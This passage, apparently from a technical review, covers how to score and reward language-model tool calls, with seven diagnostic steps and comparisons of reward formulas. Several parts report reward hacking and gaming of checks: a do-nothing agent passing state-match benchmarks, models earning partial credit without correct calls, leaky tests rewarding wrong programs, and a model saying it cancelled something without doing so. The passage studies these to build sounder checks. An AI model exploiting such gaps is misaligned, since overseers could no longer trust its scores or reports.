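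They solved this by running the queries on many databases. They first made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing 34 with 33, replacing "at least" with "more than", or dropping a condition. This gave an average of 94 altered queries per reference. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database structure and kept a database only if the reference and some altered query gave different results on it after giving the same results on every earlier one. To catch the change from "at least 34" to "more than 34", for example, a database must include a person who is exactly 34.

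The original databases missed about 5% of the altered queries. The random databases missed less than 1%, and most of those meant the same as the reference. The final collection averaged 42 databases per query. Running all the reference queries on it took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

Zhong, Yu and Klein used this collection to rescore 21 systems. Testing on a single database had overstated accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and by 11 points on the most complex queries. The official text comparison, which ignored the order of clauses, had wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. They also examined 100 queries that the text comparison rejected but their method accepted, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference.

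We can learn little from these figures about how often wrong values produce the right result, though wrong values are the error that matters most for tool calls. The official comparison ignored constants such as the 34 in the age condition. To make the methods comparable, the researchers tried the reference's constants in each model's query before running it, so a query for the wrong month could still pass.

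The same method would work for the Lyon search if a tester controlled the hotel database. The altered calls might omit the price limit, change the month or ask for one adult. The tester would then add a hotel that costs 300 euros, one with vacancies only in April, and one with only single rooms. Each altered call would return a different list from the reference call's on at least one version of the data.

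Testing a query on many databases can still miss an error. *SpotIt* (2025) used formal verification, which searches systematically for data on which two queries give different results, and found wrong queries that had passed ordinary tests. One query counted patients correctly only if no patient ID appeared twice, but the table allowed duplicates. A difference from the reference still doesn't prove that the model is wrong. *SpotIt* also lists faulty references and ambiguous questions as sources of mismatches.

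Zhong, Yu and Klein had not seen models write queries whose results differed from the reference's only in extreme cases, but they warned that this might change once researchers started to optimise for their measure. The warning applies especially when the check is also the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Passing a state match by doing nothing

A state match can pass a model that does nothing, even when the task is not a search. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the model should check the booking and refuse, but the database stays the same whether or not it does. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*.

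*τ²-Bench* can also check whether the model took required actions and gave the user certain information, but only if the task's author includes those checks. In the *τ²-Bench* case where the model transferred the customer who wanted to return two orders, the transfer passed because the expected final database was the same as the starting one and no check required the return.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps before relying on a benchmark's scoring. On *τ²-Bench*, they score a model's attempt, the same attempt without its last change to the database, and an empty attempt. They also check that the official scorer accepts the reference solution, and remove wrong attempts that it accepts. When the model's text conflicts with the database, they go by the database, since a model can say it has cancelled something without doing so.

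### Which check suits which task

Exact matching scores a given call the same way every time and doesn't require running the tool. It also catches a missing price limit on days when the limit wouldn't change the results. That makes it useful for comparing training runs, even if its scores are too low. Matching on results or state is closer to what the user wants, but it depends on the data and on what the tester thought to check. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without equivalents, which is sensible because the difference shows how much the score depends on the choice of reference.

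The better choice depends on the task:

| Task | Better yardstick | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user states every value and only one tool fits, as in a payment | Exact match, with harmless spellings allowed | There are few valid alternatives, and a wrong value can be costly |
| A search of data that the tester controls | Result match on several versions of the data | Different searches can be right, and varied data exposes lucky matches |
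| A calculation with one right answer | Match of the final answer | The steps can often come in a different order |
| A booking, cancellation or edited record | State match, plus a check for unwanted side effects | The outcome matters more than the route |
| A request that should leave the data unchanged | Check of the required lookups and the reply | Doing nothing would pass a state match |
| A search of a live service | Exact match against several accepted calls | Results can change between the two searches |

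The travel experiment with the 90% and 52% figures is a difficult case. It consists mostly of searches, for which a result match is normally fairer than an exact match. But the simulated service could not answer "Tokyo anime", so that call would have failed both. To credit it, the tester would need a service that can answer it or an evaluator that recognizes it as equivalent to "Anime, Tokyo".

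## How can one find out what the gap in a training run consists of?

When far more calls run than match, the difference may consist of wrong calls, correct calls that the check rejects, or errors in the software that runs and counts the calls. Seven steps can separate these. The sequence is a proposal that combines methods researchers have mostly used one at a time. The quickest steps come first, because a fault in the software makes every later measurement meaningless.

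### Step 1: check the apparatus

A model is connected to its tools by a chat template, which turns the conversation and the schemas into the text the model reads, and a parser, which looks for calls in the text the model writes. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured what happens when the template and parser don't suit the model.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, scored 0.00 on BFCL's simple single-call tasks when run with the settings that the documentation of vLLM, a program for serving models, gives for the Qwen2.5 family. With a template and parser made for this model, it scored 0.96 with the same weights, tasks and scorer. On multi-turn tasks, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.19. In 200 first requests, replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196.

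The model had written its calls as plain JSON, but the parser extracted only calls between a particular pair of tags. When Wang and Sang searched the stored text of 100 failed simple tasks with a more tolerant program, they found calls in 92 of them that BFCL's checker accepted. The server had not reported an error. It had sent a successful reply with an empty list of calls, as it does when a model doesn't call a tool.

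The same fault can occur in training. When Wang and Sang changed only the parser in the training software, the number of calls that ran during 150 GRPO steps rose from 10 to 16,844, but they detected no gain in success. Of 542 held-out programming problems, the model trained with the unsuitable parser solved 430 and the other solved 427. In a second evaluation, where the models could choose whether to test their code, both solved 248. The experiment had one random seed and trained only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence about whether working tools help a model learn. But it is good evidence that a normal success score doesn't prove that calls reach the tools.

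They also found that the training software has its own parser, so installing a better one in the serving program does not change how tool calls are parsed during training. They found, too, that one of the software's metrics records time in seconds, not the number of calls, although its name ends in "tool_calls".

Wang and Sang recommend counting calls at every stage between the model's text and the result. The table adds a row for the schema check.

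| Stage | Count to log | If it is much lower than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Outputs that seem to contain a call, by a written rule | – |
| Parser | Calls the parser accepts | The template or parser doesn't suit the model, or the model writes broken JSON |
| Schema check | Calls that fit the schema | The model invents names or uses wrong types |
| Dispatch | Calls sent to a tool | A limit on calls per turn discards some |
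| Execution | Calls that run without an error | The values are bad, or the tools fail or time out |
| Observation | Results that reach the model | The software loses results |

In the repaired run, the parser accepted 16,912 calls and 16,844 ran. The other 68 were extra calls in turns where the software allowed only one, so this small loss is harmless.

When the parser rejects many calls, the measured gap can change. If a model attempts 1,000 calls, the parser accepts 600 and 540 run, the executable rate is 90% of the accepted calls but 54% of the attempted ones. *AgentRobustBench* avoids this problem by sorting failures from the raw text, before parsing. It first checks whether an output is empty, then whether it lacks a usable call, and only then whether it has a wrong name or argument. An empty output often means that the model ran out of tokens, which has nothing to do with its choice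 of tool.

A good final check is to send each reference call through the same parser, tools and matching code as the model's calls. Every one should run and match. If only 94% run, a model that copied the references perfectly would also reach only 94%, and the remaining six points are due to the environment or the references.

### Step 2: fix the denominators and log each rate separately

Each rate needs a stated denominator, defined the same way at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), because a share of the calls a model makes can differ greatly from a share of the calls a task requires, as the travel experiment showed. The simplest approach is to divide each count by the number of calls made and report separately how many calls the model makes per reference call. In tasks with several calls, each reference call should pair with at most one of the model's calls.

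In an invented example of the breakdown, a model makes 1,000 calls during a training run, of which 900 run and 520 match the reference. Each row counts the calls that pass its test and all the tests above it.

| Test | Calls that pass | Lost at this test |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | 980 | 20 |
| Fits the schema | 940 | 40 |
| Runs | 900 | 40 |
| Has the reference's tool name | 870 | 30 |
| Has the same argument names | 790 | 80 |
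| Has the same argument values (exact match) | 520 | 270 |

Of the 380 calls in the gap, 30 used a different tool from the reference, 80 left out or added an argument, and 270 differed only in a value. The executable rate would still be 90% and the exact-match rate 52% if all 380 had used the wrong tool, which would be a very different problem.

*PluginEval*, whose judge compares calls with human-checked references, sorts errors in a similar order. It compares arguments only when the tool names agree, so a wrong tool doesn't also count as a wrong argument. On its 2,500 Chinese-language requests that need a tool, GPT-5.4 missed a required tool in 34% and got an argument wrong in 17%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14% and 18%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of argument errors among five models by this count.

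But a model that doesn't call a tool can't get its arguments wrong. GPT-5.4 made an argument error in about 26% of the requests where it called every required tool, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.6. By this measure, GPT-5.4 ranks second worst of the five models instead of best. Similarly, if a model stops attempting difficult calls during training, its argument errors fall as a share of all requests even though it has not become better at writing arguments.

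The breakdown should also separate the tools and, where possible, their arguments. *Agent Seer* (2026) reports that failures were concentrated in tools for Git, a system for tracking versions of code, followed by tools for files and a database, while four other groups of tools had almost none. Wrong values caused 223 of its argument failures, and wrong argument names caused only 11. In *PluginEval*, mistakes about dates and times were the most common argument error for all five models, so a search for April instead of March is a realistic error to look for.

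Sequences of calls need one more measurement. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, record how far each attempt gets before its first failed call. For any depth k, they separate two reasons why few attempts get that far:

share of all attempts whose first k calls run = share that make at least k calls × share of those whose first k calls all run

If 60 of 100 attempts make at least four calls and the first four run in 54 of those, the left side is 54% and the last term is 90%. If the 54% drops during training, more calls may be failing, or the model may only be stopping sooner. We can distinguish the two by checking whether the last term has also dropped.

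They also label the first failure in each attempt by its cause: the schema, a missing result from an earlier call, an unmet precondition, an inconsistent state or missing information. Later failures often result from the first, so counting all of them would overstate how often some causes occur.

Final success can hide these failures. In one of their tests on BFCL, Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan and completed the task in 148 of 200 attempts, but only 10 attempts ran without a failed call. These measures cover only the part of the gap that shows up when calls are executed.

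One could apply the same idea to matching by recording the first call in each attempt that differs from the reference. Suppose a task has five calls, and the model looks up the wrong city in the second. If the last three copy the city's ID, four of the five calls fail to match because of one mistake. A tool may therefore have a poor match rate simply because it comes late in the sequence.

### Step 3: plot the conditional match rate from the untrained model onward

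In the invented run, 520 of the 900 calls that run match the reference, a conditional match rate of 58%. This rate is hard to interpret without the rate before training. If the untrained model's rate was also 58%, training made more calls run without changing the share of them that match. A reward that scores all running calls equally, combined with a KL penalty, would produce this result at the optimum. If the rate started at 75%, the model has moved away from the references. If it started at 40%, something has favoured matching calls.

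A line can rise even if the reward doesn't compare calls with the references. This can happen because the service is strict, or because the model's most common call is usually the reference and training makes the model write it more often.

The untrained model can help to test the second explanation. If it takes the most probable token at every position, it writes approximately its most probable call for each prompt. Among the calls that run, the share that match the reference is roughly the highest match rate this effect alone can produce. If training raises the rate well above that share, the rise needs another explanation.

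The overall line can also move just because the mix of tools changes. Suppose location lookups match 90% of the time and hotel searches 40%. If the model makes equally many of each, the overall rate is 65%. If lookups grow to 70% of its calls, the rate rises to 75%, although the model has not improved at either. Separate lines for each tool would show that neither rate had changed.

Small changes in the rate are mostly noise. With 900 calls that run, a rate of 58% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way if all calls are independent. Calls from the same attempt usually aren't independent, so the real margin is wider. Using the same prompts and sampling settings at every checkpoint removes some of the noise.

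*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to interpret a flat line, though its example comes from programming rather than tool calls. The models trained on problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The rate at which the tests rewarded wrong programs was near its long-run level within the first few steps, then stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong outputs. Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. Without measurements from the start of training, the wrong programs at the end could easily have looked like something the models had learned.

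### Step 4: look for favourite tools, missing arguments and changes in the number of calls

If the conditional match rate falls, the next step is to find out what the model writes instead. For tools, a table with the reference's tool in the rows and the model's tool in the columns is more useful than a ranking of the most-used tools. If the model often calls web search no matter which tool the reference uses, it is probably defaulting to a safe tool, as in the experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues. Most of the requests that get a web search need one if those calls are common only in the row where the reference also uses web search.

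The "effective number" used earlier for successful outputs can also summarize tool use. It is 5 when five tools are used equally often, and falls to about 1.6 when one tool takes 90% of the calls and the other four share the rest equally. The model's number should be compared with the number for the reference calls, which may also be low.

One can count how often each optional argument appears in the references and in the model's calls. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) trained a model with 270 million parameters on example calls for phone functions such as sending texts and adjusting brightness. On 965 test requests, the model always chose the right function, but only 76.5% of its answers matched the reference exactly. They found that this gap came almost entirely from scoring. Most of the other answers lacked an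 optional true-or-false argument, such as whether to dial a number directly, which the phone software sets to "false" when it is missing.

Under a second rule that tolerates such omissions, the score rose to 100%. The untrained model's score rose only from 29.3% to 37.6%, and that of a version Google had trained for other phone functions stayed at 17.2%, so most of their errors were real. The second rule may be too generous, because it lets a model leave out any optional argument, which in this set of functions includes the text of a text message.

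In other cases, a missing argument makes the result wrong. *BioTool* (2026), which tests calls to biomedical databases, describes a model that left out the species in a search for related genes, so the call returned data for a different organism. Harmless and harmful omissions look the same in a log, so somebody has to read the tool's documentation or run the call with and without the argument to tell them apart.

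Models can differ widely in how often they call tools and still have similar success rates. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained three copies of a model on examples of using tools to study images. One copy saw examples with a single call, another with two or three, and the last with four or more. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a correct final answer. Their final accuracy was 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%, but they used a tool in 75%, 21% and 5% of attempts, respectively. An exact-match rate for the last model's calls would therefore cover only 5% of its attempts.

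The paper's simplified model of training predicts when this will happen. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts and D the accuracy of the others. The mean accuracy is then A = IC + (1 − I)D. In this model, the probability of each attempt grows in proportion to its reward minus A. Adding this up over all attempts that use a tool gives

rate of change of I = I(C − A) = I(1 − I)(C − D)

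So tool use grows only if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. If calls become rarer during a run, comparing C and D is a quick way to check whether the reward explains it. Before reinforcement learning, the model that had seen the longest examples scored 43% with tools and 64% without them, so the formula would predict the decline in calls.

In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for successful tool use raised the share of attempts with a tool call from about 20% to 100% but improved accuracy only marginally. Any calls the task didn't need would lower the exact-match rate.

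### Step 5: audit a random sample by hand

The logs show how calls differ from the references, but people have to read some of the calls to judge whether the differences matter. In the invented run, suppose auditors draw a random 200 of the 380 calls that execute but do not match the reference, and sort them into the five kinds of mismatch.

| Kind of mismatch | In the sample of 200 | Estimate for all 380 |
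|---|---|---|
| Equivalent call | 50 | 95 |
| Valid alternative | 20 | 38 |
| Right call, faulty reference | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong tool | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong or missing value | 110 | 209 |

The first three rows are right calls, 80 in all, or 40% of the sample. Applied to all 380, that is 152 calls. Together with the 520 matches, about 672 of the 1,000 calls are right, or 67%. The sample leaves some uncertainty. The standard error of the 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%. The total is then roughly 65 to 70%. (Sampling more than half of the 380 makes the true range slightly narrower.)

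So 15 of the 38 points between the two rates come from strict scoring or bad references, and changing the checker can remove them. The other 23 are real errors, which require a better model. If the auditors had accepted 180 of the 200 calls, there would be little reason to change the training.

This calculation assumes that every matching call is right, but a faulty reference can also make a wrong call match. Auditors should therefore read a sample of the 520 matches too. If 3 of 100 sampled matches are wrong, the estimate falls by about 16 calls, to 66%.

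Wang and Sang ran into a related problem when they checked a program that recognises calls in raw text. They first asked their annotator to reconsider only the cases where the annotator and the program disagreed, so agreement could only rise. The annotator made ten changes, all in the program's favour, and a standard measure of agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.94. They then had a third person review every case where two annotators and the program were not unanimous, and this person decided against the program in six of 15. Their estimate of how often the program was right when it reported a call fell from 95% to 90%. An audit that covers only mismatches has the same bias, because it can only reclassify failures as successes.

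Auditors also need to see the whole conversation. A hotel ID copied correctly from an earlier result looks arbitrary without that result. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four language-model judges on correct argument values whose source was no longer in view. Showing the judges the source raised the average score of these values by 6 to 14 points, while the scores of wrong values changed by at most 3.5. In Wang and Sang's first round, the software had truncated long outputs, and at least one annotation was wrong because the evidence was missing.

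A language model could sort the mismatches first, with people checking the doubtful cases. In *PluginEval*, three human reviewers each checked 300 of the model judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% to 97%. They confirmed every missed or unnecessary call it had reported, but only 88% to 93% of the argument errors. Argument errors make up most of the gap in the invented run, so human checking is most useful for those.

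It helps to repeat the audit on the untrained model. Suppose the conditional match rate has fallen from 75% to 58% during training. If 85% of the calls that run were correct both before and after, the model has only changed its wording. If the share of correct calls has also fallen, the drift is harmful.

### Step 6: corrupt the reference calls and count how many still run

An audit shows which errors the model makes, but not whether execution could have caught them. Software engineers have a similar problem with their tests, which may pass because the program is correct or because the tests miss its faults. In mutation testing, they deliberately add small faults to the program and count how many the tests detect.

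For tool calls, one would introduce known errors into reference calls that run. In the Lyon search, one could change March to April, remove the price limit, or search for attractions instead. Each altered call should run in a fresh copy of the environment so that earlier calls can't affect it. If 95% of the calls with the wrong month still run, a reward for execution gives the model almost no incentive to get the month right, whereas if only 10% run, the same reward strongly favours the right month.

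*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies a similar test to the programs that compute rewards. Ray generated wrong tool calls for simple scheduling, email and search tasks, and ran 500 of them through a series of increasingly strict checkers.

| Checks applied | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required arguments are present | 437 |
| + right tool name | 374 |
| + right argument values | 187 |
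| + no extra arguments | 124 |
| + no argument given twice | 62 |
| + nothing but the call in the output | 0 |

Checking argument values removed the most errors, but the size of each reduction depends on how many errors of each type Ray generated. The test set contained no correct calls, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 0. Ray's experiment didn't train a language model. A proposed extension of this method would test an environment by counting how many corrupted calls run in it.

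A better test set also includes harmless changes, such as reordered arguments or a default value written out. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports such a two-sided test for a checker of scientific files. The checker accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. Both error rates are needed to establish that it is neither too lenient nor too strict.

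Sometimes a corrupted call runs and causes an error later. A call with the wrong hotel ID may return a page of photographs without an error, but the booking then fails. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests models that operate computers, therefore counts a corruption as caught if any later check fails or the final outcome is wrong. It also records the number of steps between the corruption and the first failed check. If that number is large, a reward for each call would credit the corrupted call and penalize a later one.

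A comparison of results or states can miss a corruption when the tool itself is faulty. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked whether the tools in four benchmarks match their descriptions. A car-rental tool in one benchmark includes the end time in its success message but doesn't store it, so calls with different end times leave the same state. A telephone tool in *τ²-Bench* is supposed to add data only to active lines, but the code that enforces this is disabled, and the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

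They found seven such faults among 34 tools that change data. Their automatic checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it, usually because none of its trial calls revealed them. A corruption test can fail in the same way, so it should use errors the audit found in the model's own calls as well as invented ones.

### Step 7: retrain briefly with one part of the reward changed

The first six steps can show that a reward doesn't score dates and that the model gets dates wrong, but not that the missing score caused the errors, because the model might have made them under any reward. One has to train again to test whether it did.

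Zhang's experiment has a good design to follow. Zhang trained two copies of a programming model on the same 250 problems, for the same 400 steps and with the same settings. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per problem. Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds, then scored all the models on problems they had not trained on, using the larger kind of test set.

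The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined were actually incorrect. But on new problems, the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.2 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. So a reward error that looks serious in an audit may do little harm over a short run. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the result may not apply to larger models or longer training.

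For the invented run, one copy would keep the original reward and the other would also earn points for correct argument values. If the second copy's conditional match rate rises and auditors find more of its calls right, the missing reward for values was at least part of the cause. If only the match rate rises, the model has probably learned the references' wording, such as the comma in "Anime, Tokyo". If neither rises, the model may never write the right value during training, so there is nothing to reinforce. Sampling the untrained model 16 times per prompt would show how often that happens.

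Comparing rewards requires several seeds for each. When Wang and Sang evaluated the same checkpoint twice, the number of solved problems differed by two out of 542, and separate training runs usually vary more. If the match rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, then with five seeds for each reward, a difference of less than about three points could easily be chance.

With GRPO, adding a reward term also changes the influence of the other terms, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. A change in the match rate might therefore come from a weaker execution reward rather than from the new term. A third run with less weight on execution and no new term would help separate these two causes.

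The run must also be long enough, because the exact-match rate can rise at first and fall only once most calls run.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Many outputs look like calls, but the parser accepts few | The template or parser doesn't suit the model | Parse the stored text again, then replace template and parser together |
| Some reference calls fail to run or match themselves | A fault in the environment, references or checker | Repair it and measure all checkpoints again |
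| More calls run, and the conditional match rate is flat | The reward is indifferent between the calls that run | Corrupt each argument and count how many calls still run |
| The conditional match rate falls | Drift towards more likely or safer calls | Break it down by tool and argument, and audit the first and last checkpoints |
| The conditional match rate rises without a reward for matching | A strict environment, or a model that writes its favourite call more often | Compare with the untrained model's most probable calls |
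| The overall rate changes, but not the rate for any one tool | A different mix of tools | Compare the mix with that of the references |
| One tool replaces many others | A retreat to a safe tool | Retrain without the execution reward |
| Many calls lack the same optional argument | A harmless default or a lost condition | Run the calls with and without the argument |
| Most calls match, but the model makes few | Early stopping or avoidance of tools | Divide by the reference calls, and compare success with and without tools |
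| Auditors accept most mismatches | Scoring that is too narrow | Accept equivalent calls and score all checkpoints again |
| Auditors reject most mismatches, and corrupted calls run | Errors that execution can't detect | Retrain with a reward for argument values |
| A new reward raises the match rate but not the share of right calls | Learning the wording of the references | Test on tasks whose references use different wording |

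## Which rewards narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

A reward can narrow the gap between calls that run and calls that match the reference by scoring what execution doesn't test, especially the argument values. If only a perfect match earns a reward, a model that rarely produces one has little to learn from, and a correct call worded differently from the reference earns nothing. If partly correct calls also earn points, training can reinforce calls with wrong values. Rewarding the outcome instead avoids some of these problems, but it requires working tools and constrains the call itself less.

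### Full marks or nothing

Zhang, Dong and colleagues, in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, used the strictest design. Their reward for the Tool-N1 models is

reward = 1 if the format is right and the tool name and all arguments equal the reference, otherwise 0

The format is right if the model writes its reasoning and its call in separate marked sections. If one attempt searches for hotels in March and another in April, only the March search earns the point.

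This design uses stored requests and reference calls, so no tools have to run during training. Training on nearly 70,000 examples this way raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL's single-turn tasks from 76.95% to 84.82%.

The drawback is that failed attempts provide no signal, which also led Cheng and colleagues to give partial credit. If a model writes the reference call 5% of the time, about 81% of groups of four attempts contain no match, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

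### Points for each part

To get a signal from imperfect calls, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score the parts separately:

points = tool-name overlap + argument-name overlap + number of correct values

reward = 6 × points ÷ maximum points − 3

Each overlap is the number of names shared by the model's call and the reference, divided by the number of names that appear in either. If a task has several reference calls, the formula sums the argument terms over the best pairing of calls. The result ranges from −3 to 3, and a correctly formatted answer earns one more point.

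The Lyon reference has six arguments, so the maximum score is 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. Candidate D, which leaves out the price limit, has the right tool, five of the six argument names and five correct values. It scores 1 + 5/6 + 5 = 6.83 points, which gives a reward of 2.125.

Suppose the four attempts at the Lyon request are candidates A, B, D and F. The table gives each one's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. It leaves out the format point, which is the same for all four.

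| Candidate | Reward for running only | Exact match | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same call as the reference | 1 (0) | 1 (+1.73) | 3 (+0.84) |
| B: "Lyon, France" instead of "Lyon" | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 2.25 (+0.47) |
| D: no price limit | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 2.125 (+0.40) |
| F: search for attractions, city only | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | −2.125 (−1.71) |

A reward for running gives all four calls the same score. Exact match rewards only A, so B, which harmlessly uses "Lyon, France", scores as low as F, which searches for attractions. ToolRL's formula separates F from the rest but gives B and D nearly the same score, although B returns the right hotels and D does not apply the user's budget.

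B and D also get a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. Their advantage depends on the other calls in the group. If the group were two copies of A with B and D, the advantages of B and D would be about −0.84 and −1.15. Partial credit therefore helps imperfect calls displace worse ones at first, then makes them less likely once perfect calls are common. This includes calls with "Lyon, France", so the model learns the wording of the reference as well as its meaning.

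The two other wrong candidates also score well. The search for April (E) has two wrong dates and scores 1.5. The call with "two" as the number of adults (G) scores 2.25, the same as B, although it fails the schema check. ToolRL's formula never runs the call, so the score doesn't depend on whether the service would accept a value.

### No credit for the arguments of a wrong tool

ToolRL's formula also gives points for correct arguments in a call to the wrong tool, so F gets some for its city. If the attractions tool also took dates and a number of adults, a call to it with all four values right would score 0.5, above the middle of the scale.

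Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, remove this credit by making each level depend on the one before:

- A call to the wrong tool scores 0.
- The right tool scores 0.4.
- The right set of argument names adds 0.3.
- If all the values are right as well, the call gets the last 0.3.

Under this reward, A scores 1, B 0.7, D 0.4 and F 0. In the same group of four, D now has a negative advantage (−0.34) and B still has a positive one (+0.47), as they should. But the April search also scores 0.7, the same as "Lyon, France", because the score is the same for one wrong value as for five. The researchers normalize arguments before comparing them, which might remove some differences in spelling. For tasks with several calls, the reward is the average over the reference calls, and extra calls do not lower it.

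*MATCH* compares this reward with the two earlier ones on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same 4,000 training examples. It also tests a curriculum that picks requests of suitable difficulty as the model improves. The table shows accuracy on BFCL and on API-Bank, a benchmark of dialogues that involve 73 tools.

| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
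|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| ToolRL | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MATCH | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The order is the same in all four columns. Without the curriculum, MATCH's reward beats ToolRL's by about two points. Much of its larger lead on API-Bank appears only when the reward is combined with the curriculum. Training with exact match and no curriculum lowered the model's API-Bank score below the 62.5% it had before training.

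In another comparison, Liu and colleagues switched off parts of the MATCH reward. With points for tool names only, accuracy on API-Bank was 64.2%. Adding argument names raised it to 69.5%, and adding values raised it to 72.2%. The percentages imply that the value term gained 22 correct answers among the 131 hardest tests but lost six among the other 466, even though the benchmark checks arguments. Raising the value term's weight to 0.6 of the total reduced it to 69.3%, the lowest accuracy among the seven weightings they tried.

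### Why two studies disagree about partial credit

Qian and colleagues tested coarser versions of their reward. The coarsest gives points for correctness only if every call matches completely. On BFCL, it lowered overall accuracy from 46.2% to 36.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 53.0% to 51.4% for a Qwen model with 3 billion, and from 44.1% to 36.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion.

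These losses had different causes. The small Qwen model wrote calls almost as accurately as before (76.4% instead of 78.0% on BFCL's non-live comparison of calls), but it recognised only 12% of the requests for which no tool was suitable, down from 56%. The Llama model recognised such requests about as often as before, but its accuracy on the comparison of calls fell from 74% to 52%. Only the Llama result clearly supports the idea that partial credit helps a model match the reference.

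In the Tool-N1 experiments, partial credit lowered performance. The model reached 84.82% with all-or-nothing rewards. Giving 0.2 points for the right format, even if the call was wrong, lowered this to 83.74%, and giving another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to earn partial credit without getting the whole call right.

The two studies tested different kinds of partial credit, however. In the Tool-N1 variant, a model gets 0.4 points for the right format and tool, and nothing more until every argument is correct. A call with one wrong value therefore scores the same as a call with three. ToolRL rewards each correct value, and six of the eight available points in the Lyon example are for values. Partial credit seems more useful when it covers the parts of a call that the model still gets wrong.

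The amount of data may matter too. The *MATCH* comparison, which favours partial credit, used the same base model as Tool-N1 but about one seventeenth as many examples. With Tool-N1's 70,000 examples, a model may produce enough fully correct calls for a strict reward to reinforce. None of these studies varied the number of examples and the reward together, so this is only a plausible explanation.

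Qian and colleagues also changed the balance between the format and correctness rewards during training. Gradually shifting weight from format to correctness raised accuracy by 0.8 and 2.8 points for the two larger models and lowered it by 0.5 points for the smallest. A sudden switch after 30 steps lowered accuracy for all three.

### Checking the outcome and the required actions

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, train on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the tools change files, databases and other records. They give one reward for the whole attempt:

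reward = state match × required actions

Both factors are 0 or 1, and the second is 1 only if the attempt includes every essential reference call with the correct parameters. The model can therefore add lookups, and it can make different calls between the required ones as long as the final state is right. If an unwanted change remains at the end, the reward is 0.

A hotel search changes nothing, so the first factor is always 1 on the Lyon request. The second factor then acts much like exact match and would probably reject both "Lyon, France" and the call without a price limit. The design's extra freedom is useful mainly for tasks that change something.

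Rewarding only fully correct tasks gives an even sparser signal than exact match on single calls, because one mistake anywhere in a long task earns the same 0 as doing nothing. GRPO also gets little signal from a very good model. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each of five steps right, all eight attempts in a group are perfect 67% of the time.

RC-GRPO creates variety on purpose. The researchers first train the model on successful and failed attempts, each with a label for high or low reward in the prompt, so that it learns to produce either kind on demand. During reinforcement learning, they give each attempt in a group one of the two labels at random. If a share p of attempts get the high label and the two labels lead to average rewards that differ by at least ε, then in a group of G attempts

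expected variance of the rewards ≥ (G − 1)/G × p(1 − p) × ε²

The variance is therefore unlikely to vanish as long as the model behaves differently under the two labels. After training, the model always gets the high label.

With ordinary supervised training followed by GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B solved 48.75% of the test tasks. Training on labelled attempts before GRPO raised this to 73.75%, and also using the labels during GRPO raised it to 85%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 80 tasks, so the last increase would be nine tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 35%, 46.25% and 48.75% with the same three methods.

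These runs suggest that a sparse reward can leave much of a model's potential unused unless the training method compensates. To compensate, the researchers had to collect failed attempts and add a training stage. Because all the runs used the same reward, they don't show that checking state and actions is better than comparing calls.

### A mixture of five terms

Abdelaziz and colleagues call their method PROVE and combine five terms:

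reward = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × tool names + 0.1 × values

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Validity | For each call, one third each for a real tool name, required arguments of the right types, and running without an error |
| Coverage | The share of reference calls made in a valid order, with all the reference's argument names present |
| Efficiency | A penalty for calls beyond a budget, which is the number of reference calls plus half as many again, rounded up |
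| Tool names | The share of the model's calls whose tool appears in the reference |
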